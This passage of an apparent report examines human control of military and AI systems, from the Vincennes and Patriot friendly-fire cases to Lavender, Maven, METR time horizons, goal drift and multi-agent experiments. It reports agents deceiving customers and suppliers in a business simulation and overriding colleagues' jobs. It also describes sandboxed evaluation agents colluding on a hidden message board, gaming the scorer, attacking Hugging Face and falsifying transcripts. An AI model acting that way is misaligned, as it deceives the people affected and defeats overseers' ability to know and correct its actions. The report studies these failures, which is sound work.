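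One popular explanation for the downing of the Iran Air flight by the cruiser *Vincennes* is that the network linking the ships was at fault. Each ship in a group gives every radar contact a track number, and a data link merges the numbers when two ships are tracking the same aircraft. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gives a timeline. *Vincennes* first labelled the airliner 4474. About a minute later the frigate *Sides* reported the same aircraft as 4131, and the cruiser's system replaced its own number with that one. About three minutes later, the British warship *Manchester* joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away.

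Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, presents the consequence as fact, saying that the captain asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the other aircraft. Fogarty's timeline does not include this question. His inquiry concluded that no track "crossover" had occurred, but that finding concerns whether two aircraft ever shared the number 4131, so it does not rule out confusion over the old number, 4474.

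One entry in the timeline gives Cox's version some support. About two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, although the ship's own data put it at about 380. The operator held a different post from those two crew members, so the match may be a coincidence. *The Vicennes incident*, by researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, also treats the swapped numbers as one possible explanation. The system certainly reassigned the number, but nobody has shown that this changed the captain's decision.

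The inquiry had other explanations for the false reports of a descent. The officer who made most of them may have read out the falling range and been misunderstood, or he may have confused range with altitude on his screen. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit what he expects.

That expectation had come largely from the design of a transponder display. An operator selected the airliner's symbol as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The symbol moved with the airliner, but the area from which the equipment accepted transponder replies stayed over the runway until someone moved it by hand. The operator left it there for almost 90 seconds, during which he saw a military code associated with Iranian F-14s, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and announced an F-14.

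A colleague then attached the F-14 label to the contact on the ship's large display, and *Vincennes* reported an F-14 to the regional task force commander. The commander agreed to an attack, provided the ship first issued a warning. He had no usable live data link to check the identification, so his agreement relied on the ship's report even though it looked like a second opinion. The captain of *Sides* correctly judged that the aircraft was no threat. According to Cox, the captain kept this to himself because he assumed that the more advanced cruiser had better information.

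The Department of Defense inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to shoot. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude, and his air-warfare adviser passed on the reports of a descent without looking at the smaller display that could. Of the senior officers who reviewed the inquiry, General George Crist thought the last of these reports might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe doubted that it had determined the captain's decision.

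The case is weak evidence against automated decisions, since people identified the aircraft and turned the firing key. It is better evidence that a human in the loop can lack knowledge of the system's state, the first condition of control, even when the correct information is a few feet away.

### Patriot and two friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. As Fox News reported, they also shot down an American and a British fighter, killing three aircrew, and wrongly tracked a third aircraft, whose pilot responded by bombing the radar.

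The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, using criteria the board considered too broad. The Tornado's identification transponder was not working, so it did not answer the battery's electronic challenge. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew without a wider view of the airspace. They had little time and what appeared to be a missile coming at them, so they fired. The board thought they would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly with that wider view.

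The American loss was a Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that interference between Patriot radars probably created a false ballistic-missile track. A commander told a battery to ready its launchers, intending only to prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and its missiles hit White's jet.

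The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed these incidents. Its full report is classified, but SpaceNews reported that the published summary concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. The panel also criticised poor identification of aircraft and the failure to combine Patriot data with data from other sensors. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" to the panel, which was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) had already rated electronic identification as having "low reliability", and mentioned jammed communications and "atrophied" crew skills.

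Most of these accidents combined faults of several kinds.

| Case | Software or display | Network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Clock conversion lost accuracy with running time | No known part | Officials assumed short runs and gave no limit in hours |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Transponder area did not follow the aircraft; no altitude on large screens | Reused track number; false label passed to others | Operators misreported the altitude, and an adviser did not check |
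| Tornado, 2003 | Criteria for a hostile missile too broad | No link to the wider air picture; no transponder reply | Crew accepted the computer's classification |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic mode turned "ready" into "fire" | False track, probably from radar interference | Commander did not foresee the effect of the order |

In the 1988 case, integration spread an error, because a ship passed a false label to its superiors through its connections with them. In the 2003 case, a crew had a false label that others might have corrected, but it lacked a connection to them. Connecting a system to more sources therefore improves control only if some of those sources are independent of the error and somebody compares them.

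*Vincennes* also weighs against the Defense Science Board's proposal to give operators a larger role, because people made every important decision there. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had the final say before firing. Accident inquiries can only give examples of people accepting a machine's wrong answer, but experiments on over-reliance have since measured how often they do so.

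### Drones at Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia

In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, told *New Scientist* that in a test, the company's drones had found and killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut without an operator's involvement. He was speaking at a press conference arranged by a Ukrainian embassy. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) reported that, according to Kokhanovskyy, nobody had put the method into wider use.

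InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that quadcopters flew a programmed route to the front line, switched to an AI mode nicknamed "Terminator", and were supposed to detect and attack any target within a set area. It adds that drones with human pilots later inspected the area and found "a couple" of dead soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's opinion article *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) says there were ten autonomous drones and quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

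The date of the test is also uncertain. *Ukraine* (Toggweiler), a Swiss news report that also mentions a destroyed truck, places the test two years earlier, which would mean 2024. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) also says "about two years ago" but places it during Ukraine's counter-offensive, which took place in 2023.

ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) attributes the claim of full autonomy to the manufacturer, and the claim rests on that company's account. The piloted drones' observations support the claim that soldiers died in the area, but they do not establish how the software classified the soldiers, or whether it would have attacked a farmer or a Ukrainian patrol in the same place. A Ukrainian commander quoted by InternetUA said his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people make the key decisions.

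In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, drawing on a *New York Times* report, writes that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis found that the drone had no link to an operator and used a commercial Nvidia chip to steer itself. The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

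The forensic finding is evidence of autonomous flight. It is weaker evidence of autonomous targeting, because people had chosen the type of target beforehand and a collision with a building seems to have determined who died. The account does not show that the software selected the three victims, or even that it chose between several possible tanks.

The distinction matters because weapons that strike without an operator's decision have long existed. In Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations notes that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in this sense. Jean-Marc Rickli, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, regards weapons that select and attack targets nobody determined in advance as the new development. The Bakhmut test would fit that description if Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, but the evidence from Zaporizhzhia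 does not settle whether that drone would.

Both cases involve short closed loops, which end when the drone explodes. A small quadcopter's battery rarely lasts an hour, so these drones had little time for their behavior to drift, and each could attack only once.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

AI has affected far more people in Gaza through lists of suspected militants than through self-guided drones. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of an Israeli system called Lavender in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents and scored each person's likelihood of belonging to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

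The officers said the army approved the broad use of these lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts.

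A separate program alerted officers when a marked man entered his home. Sometimes he had left by the time the bomb fell, and the strike killed his family but not him. As with the late reports in the patrol-flight example, people acted on information that had been correct when the system produced it but had since gone out of date.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot check either version against the system's logs. The two sides agree that a person was involved between the listing of a target and the strike, but disagree about how much that person did.

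Lavender was therefore not strictly a closed loop, but a slower loop could have formed even with officers approving the names. Strikes cause people to move house, change telephones and contact different relatives. A system that scores people by such behaviour would use those changes in producing the next list. An officer who sees one name for 20 seconds could not notice this effect, because it would show up only across thousands of names.

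### Maven and Agent Network

The Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and uses AI to mark possible targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the output of the roughly 2,000-person cell used in the 2003 Iraq war. Each person therefore handled about a hundred times as much work, and unless the checks became faster, each target received less human attention.

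The performance figures from that period are public only because the journalist Katrina Manson obtained them. She reported for Bloomberg in February 2024 that soldiers recognised tanks correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, and that Maven's figure dropped below 30% in snow. The 2024 figures are a poor guide to what Maven can recognise now. The drop in snow is more informative, because a commander in a cold country could not have predicted it from the 60% average.

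American officials said at the time that people checked Maven's suggestions before any strike. An analyst reviews the object Maven has marked, a commander approves it as a target, and someone sends the order to a weapon. Maven runs continuously, but people make these decisions after its sensors detect an object and before a weapon strikes it.

Agent Network moves more of the preparatory work to software, because its agents prepare the options that commanders see. The Department of War's assurance that the system does not itself select or strike targets is weaker than it may appear.

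The officers who described Lavender could have given the same assurance, since each of them formally accepted a name before anyone attacked. A commander with ten minutes, three options and access to the underlying intelligence really chooses between the options. If the same commander receives a new option every 20 seconds, the agents make most of the choice, even though the formal description of the system has not changed. The rigorous testing that the department promised would miss this difference if it examined only the quality of the options. Testers would also have to measure how often commanders reject bad options when options arrive as fast as the agents produce them.

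The table sorts the systems by what they do without waiting for a person.

| System | Steps it takes by itself | Where a person acts | Closed loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode | Detects, classifies and fires | Chooses the mode and can stop it | Yes, for seconds or minutes at a time |
| Aegis aboard *Vincennes* | Tracks aircraft and shares the tracks | Identified the aircraft and turned the firing key | No |
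| Bakhmut drones | Searched, selected and attacked, by the maker's account | Set the area and launched | Yes, for one flight, if the account is accurate |
| Zaporizhzhia drone | Steered itself; choice of target unclear | Set the type of target and launched | Yes for steering; unknown for targeting |
| Lavender | Scored people and listed names | Approved each name and ordered the strike | No, though approval could be very brief |
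| Maven | Combines data and marks objects | Approves the target and the strike | No |
| Agent Network | Scans systems and prepares options | Selects and strikes, according to the Department of War | Not for weapons |

In these cases, the closed loops that ended in an attack were short, and the AI systems that ran for long periods passed their results to a person. A Patriot battery comes closest to combining long operation with a closed loop that ends in an attack. It can stay on for days and fire automatically, but its software follows fixed rules and each engagement is brief.

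### The hours nobody counted

Estimating how often a system fails requires both the number of failures and the number of hours in which a failure could have happened. Investigators usually establish only the number of failures. GAO reconstructed 100 hours of one Patriot battery's operation at Dhahran, but it did not count how many other batteries ran past the 20-hour limit without encountering a Scud. Those batteries had the same fault, but they were not investigated because no accident occurred.

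The 2003 war is a partial exception. The Defense Science Board's summary mentions about 41,000 coalition flights, or one friendly aircraft shot down for every 20,500 flights. The two friendly aircraft were also 18% of the eleven aircraft and missiles that Patriots apparently shot down. Either figure is reasonable to quote, but neither is a rate per hour, and neither would hold in a war with fewer friendly aircraft and more enemy missiles.

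The record also over-represents errors that kill people. If the operator aboard *Vincennes* had mislabelled an airliner that then turned away, there would have been no inquiry and probably no reason to save the tapes. Records of such near misses would be the best source of information about how often an integrated system passes on a false label.

Much of the remaining record is secret. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the published *Vincennes* inquiry has names and technical passages blacked out. The newest weapons may leave no record to release. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when jamming cuts a drone's link, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. American commanders in 1991, by contrast, had recorders they could have attached.

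There is no public record of a language-model agent running a closed weapons loop for days or weeks. Armed forces may or may not have tried it in secret. The available evidence on how such agents behave over long runs comes from experiments and from incidents with civilian agents, where researchers can read the logs.

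## Experiments with AI agents that run for long or work in teams

Nearly all published experiments on long-running agents involve civilian work, such as fixing software, trading shares or running a simulated shop. Unlike accident investigators, researchers can repeat a run thirty times and count how often it goes wrong.

### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025). To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an agent six separate attempts at each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

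In November 2026 METR tested models on a new, harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy. Only 31 of the earlier 228 tasks took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and by May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

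A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 27 hours, not to how long an agent can run unsupervised. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 27-hour task in an afternoon. The naval agent's horizon indicates how hard a single problem it can solve, but not what its memory will contain on the twentieth day. If it makes a judgement every ten minutes and gets 99% of them right, it will make about 43 mistakes in 30 days.

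The 27-hour figure is also imprecise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human task times could plausibly move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true figure could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

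The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a scientific review written for governments, judged that long autonomous operation was not yet feasible. At the start of the year, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and the best public models have since improved on that more than fivefold. In September OpenAI announced that its agents could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that the agents work under human direction. The February judgement is out of date for software tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, but it holds up better for tasks that need high reliability or have no clear measure of success.

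### From half the time to nearly always

A commander would not accept an agent that succeeds half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a constant hazard, the same assumption that gave the failure rates for 72-hour and 30-day runs, could convert METR's figures to higher reliability. Suppose a long task is a chain of small steps, the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, and any failure ruins the task. The horizon at success rate p is then

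T(p) = T(50%) × log₂(1/p)

For 90% success, log₂(1/0.9) is 0.152, so a 27-hour horizon shrinks to about 4 hours. For 99% it shrinks to 23 minutes.

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which can be used to test the formula. A constant hazard implies that the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon. On METR's original task set, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. Both models failed at short tasks more often than a constant hazard predicts.

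The table applies Ord's formula to a 27-hour horizon and compares the result with a curve like those METR fits, using GPT-5's ratio of 80% horizon to 50% horizon.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Curve shaped like GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

Both figures in the bottom row are extrapolated. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The curves for newer models may also differ in shape from GPT-5's. For now, Ord's 4 hours and 23 minutes are better read as optimistic estimates.

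METR's repeated attempts at the same tasks give a second reason to doubt the formula. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task, six attempts would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on about another third. Its success therefore depended much more on the particular task than on luck.

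This makes failures slightly easier to foresee. If an agent fails on the same tasks each time, people can identify those tasks and keep the agent away from them. But they can identify only the tasks they have tried, and a task group at war will meet situations that no tester thought to include.

### Work without an answer key

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. The figures that companies publish about their own staff's use of agents are much lower than METR's.

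Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares company data with the task horizons that benchmark scores imply. By his ratios, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. A constant hazard again fits badly, since a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks would imply 80% success on tasks of about 52 minutes.

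Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If 15% of requests were impossible whatever their length, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and it might manage that only on very short tasks. The 12-minute figure therefore partly measures how people assign work. But officers also give unclear or impossible orders, so a military agent would face the same difficulty.

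Models also do worse where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving on these tasks too, but from a lower start. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below" a year earlier, according to the same report.

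METR's time horizons are a better guide to work such as identifying a ship, which has a right answer even though the crew may learn it too late, than to deciding which sector to leave unwatched. That decision more closely resembles the judgement tasks, because nobody may ever establish whether it was right.

### Extending the trend

Small differences in doubling time matter when planners project time horizons forward. A 27-hour horizon would reach about 90 hours in a year if it doubled every seven months, the pace METR first reported in 2025. It would reach about 270 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months, and about 460 hours if it doubled every 89 days, the pace METR calculated in January 2026 for progress since 2024.

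*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how fast an expert's view can change. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By March she thought this "much too conservative", because METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast, but the comparison is loose because the figure came from different tasks.

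Even if time horizons double at a steady rate, each doubling may not represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters can therefore estimate when models will handle longer software tasks, but they cannot predict which new abilities a navy will find in an agent after its supplier updates the model.

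### Goals that shift during a run

Experiments on drift test whether an agent keeps working towards its original goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had agents manage a simulated share portfolio. The initial instructions set a goal, and pressures in the simulation then favoured a competing one. In some runs, the agent also worked on a temporary goal first, after which it was supposed to return to the original.

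All the models drifted from their goals to some degree. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the agent's own history. An agent that had repeatedly bought one kind of share tended to keep buying it after the reason for buying it had gone.

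*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and found that they mostly resisted the same pressure. However, when the researchers started a run with the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many of the newer models continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A model's skill at ranking instructions by authority poorly predicted whether it would resist.

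This result suggests that replacing the naval agent's model might not fully correct its drift. A navy might install a better model but keep the agent's memory, because the watch officers need the context. The new model could then inherit the old one's drift along with its notes. The experiments used share trading and a simulated emergency room, so they show that such inheritance is possible, but not how often it would occur at sea.

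Business simulations test longer runs. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine, which involved ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. A run could exceed 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that collapsed, as agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders or went off on irrelevant tangents from which they rarely recovered. These collapses did not coincide with the agent's working memory filling up, so a supervisor could not have used a full memory as a warning.

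Newer models are much steadier at this work than the older ones, which lost sight of the goal. Andon Labs, the company behind the simulation, later released a version that covers a year of business and starts each agent with $500. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. Its instructions told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it pursued that goal too far. According to Andon Labs, it arranged prices with competitors, misled suppliers and told a customer that a refund was on its way when it had decided not to pay one.

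### Random and consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) study this difference in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They ask whether capable models fail mostly by pursuing a goal that nobody intended or by acting inconsistently. To measure it they run a model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around that average. The paper calls the share of the error that comes from variance "incoherence".

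Suppose a sector contains ten fishing boats. One agent reports 14 in every run, and another reports 6 in half its runs and 14 in the rest. Both have an average squared error of 16, but the first agent's error is all bias (incoherence 0) and the second's is all variance (incoherence 1). Averaging four independent runs cuts the second agent's expected squared error to 4 but leaves the first agent's at 16.

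Across the tasks and leading models in the study, the longer a model spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings, but not all.

It is easy to read too much into this finding. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise even as the model gets much better. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 3 to 2, incoherence rises from 25% to 67% while total error drops from 12 to 3.

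Bias also includes errors that do not come from pursuing a wrong goal. The same formula can be applied to GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours, a third of which had mixed results. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on those mixed tasks, variance made up only about a sixth of its error. Bias on the same tasks made up another sixth, and the remaining two thirds came from tasks that it failed every time. The most likely explanation for those consistent failures is that GPT-5 lacked the skill, not that it was pursuing a different goal.

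Consistent and random errors call for different precautions. Testers can find a consistent error in a single run if it includes the situation that triggers the error. A random error that occurs in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in a hundred test runs.

A long run can also turn a random error into a consistent one. If the naval agent misidentifies a ship by chance on Monday and writes "merchant ship" in its memory, it will give every later watch the same wrong answer. Asking again on Thursday will not reveal that a different run on Monday would have produced a different label. *The Hot Mess of AI* compares separate runs, so it provides little evidence about how errors become fixed within one run that lasts for weeks.

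### A team of nine and nobody in charge of safety

Armed forces are likely to use agents in groups, with one for sensors, one for logistics and others for planning. Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, read the records of several popular multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. Some came from the system's design, for instance when agents repeated finished steps or did not recognise that the task was over. Others happened when agents withheld information or ignored what another agent had sent them. The rest came from missing or faulty checks on the result.

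*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared the safety of teams of AI agents with that of single agents. In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. The budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 28 patients with sepsis, so no program could meet both goals. The experiment measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

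In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same Claude model. A second task, also with incompatible goals, was to build a news recommender that attracted readers without spreading misinformation. The table gives the team's safety score minus the single agent's.

| Model | Sepsis (percentage points) | News recommender (percentage points) |
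|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 | between −12 and −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | between −12 and −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | between −12 and −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | between −12 and −17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |

On the sepsis task, a gap of 59 points means that the team's program missed about 16 more of the 28 patients. Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. Testing the model alone, or testing a team of it on news, would have given no warning of the team's poor performance on sepsis.

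Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Each programmer in a team worked on its own part, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data and discover that it was missing patients. Team agents that did notice were also less likely to try to fix the problem. Across all the models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. In the news task, the same explanation consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

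Several remedies were unreliable. Peer review did not close the gap between the teams and the single agent on the sepsis task, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close it either, nor did requiring agents to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped some models. The best results came from having the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and making one programmer the safety lead, with the power to change anyone's work. This combination brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's level, and nearly did the same for the news teams of every model except Opus 4.6.

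In military terms, the safety lead had knowledge of the whole system and authority to correct it, which are two of the four conditions of control. Making every agent responsible failed, which is a warning for any staff that gives each section its own agent and instructs them all to respect civilian protection. In a third experiment, on consulting proposals, a team using Opus 4.1 scored higher than a single agent when it had an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation.

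A military force could apply these results only to a limited extent. The remedy restores the behaviour of one agent working alone, so it is only as good as that agent's judgement. All the models came from one company, all the agents shared a goal and a workspace, and nobody was trying to deceive or jam them.

### Separate users and a shared resource

Ships in a task group often need the same aircraft at the same time. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this kind of competition with civilian examples. It compared a single agent that served every user, called a coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Agents in some teams could exchange messages, but those in "silent" teams could not.

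In one setting, 4 to 16 AI agents acting as researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team that could exchange messages achieved 30% and a team that could not achieved 7%. Larger teams did worse partly because most of their members did nothing. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Some GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank their colleagues' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run.

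Another setting involved group orders and bookings in which one user had a special request, such as an early meal because of medication. The request went to the agent that placed the order in 94 to 99% of runs, but that agent read it before ordering in only 47 to 67%. In the naval equivalent, an officer's correction arrives in time, but the agent acts before opening it. Sending a correction and receiving confirmation of its delivery therefore do not satisfy the second condition of control.

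Which fix worked depended on what had caused the failure. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had gone wrong, and with Opus 5 a plain rerun honoured the request 46% of the time. Letting only a team leader place the order gave about the same result, 47%, but blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73%. In the computing-budget setting, a leader did help at every team size, because the teams there had lacked someone to set priorities.

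Communication was less important in a simulated clinic, where agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar. For four of the five models, teams without messaging did at least as well as teams with it, because every agent could read the same patient notes. Among patients whose medical details were scattered, Opus 5's team failed to book some in time. In 57% of those cases, the agent handling the case had all the relevant facts but still did not make the booking.

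Jamming could stop the agents in a task group from messaging each other in the middle of an operation. Results from the clinic setting suggest that a shared record that survives the loss of messages would reduce the harm, though at sea the jamming may cut off the record as well. A single coordinator would avoid many of these failures, but every ship would then depend on one agent and be affected by its mistakes. Several of the experimental settings covered hours of simulated time at most, and none covered days, so the experiments do not show whether such teams would learn to cooperate over a long deployment.

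### Agents that were supposed to be separate

In July 2026 OpenAI had the opposite problem, because agents it meant to keep apart worked together. The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation, each in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

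Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, investigated the incident with two METR staff members. Their reconstruction suggests that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any task in the evaluation, and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the results.

The incident shows that long runs do not always become increasingly random, since the group kept working towards the same unintended goal for several days despite any mistakes by individual agents. It also settles part of the question the International AI Safety Report raised in February, because agents evidently can sustain a joint project for days without a person directing them.

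Investigators had trouble establishing what had happened. noze reports that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained falsified material. The first condition of control is knowing the system's state. A supervisor who relies on an agent's log for this therefore needs a record that the agent cannot alter.

One incident is not enough to tell how often separation fails. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week, and there is no public count of similar evaluations in which the agents stayed apart. The agents were also working on hacking tasks, so their attack on another company's computers is less surprising than it would be from an agent that schedules patrol flights. An armed force would probably give its agents fewer permissions and watch them more closely, but it would also connect them to more valuable systems.

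The lesson that applies most directly to military systems is the danger of assuming that agents shown as separate on a diagram are separate in practice. Armed forces separate systems to protect secrets, to limit what allies can see and to obtain independent checks. A staff might have one agent propose targets and a second verify them, and treat their agreement as stronger evidence than either agent's judgment alone. If the agents can influence each other, their agreement is as weak a check as the regional commander's approval of the attack by *Vincennes*.

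## Experiments with human supervisors

Armed forces usually respond to the risk of such failures by assigning a person to supervise the system. Psychologists have studied that job for decades, mostly with pilots, plant operators and students at simulated controls. Their performance is worst when they are most needed, which is when a normally reliable system fails.

### Losing track while watching

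The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who only monitor a system lose track of its state, and then respond slowly or wrongly when it fails. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris ran a well-known test of it in 1995, using a navigation task that a computer program could take over to different degrees. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, sets out their five levels:

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
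|---|---|---|
| No automation | Nothing | Decides and acts |
| Decision support | Suggests | Decides and acts |
| Consensual AI | Decides and acts | Agrees to each action |
| Monitored AI | Decides and acts | Can veto |
| Full automation | Decides and acts | Nothing |

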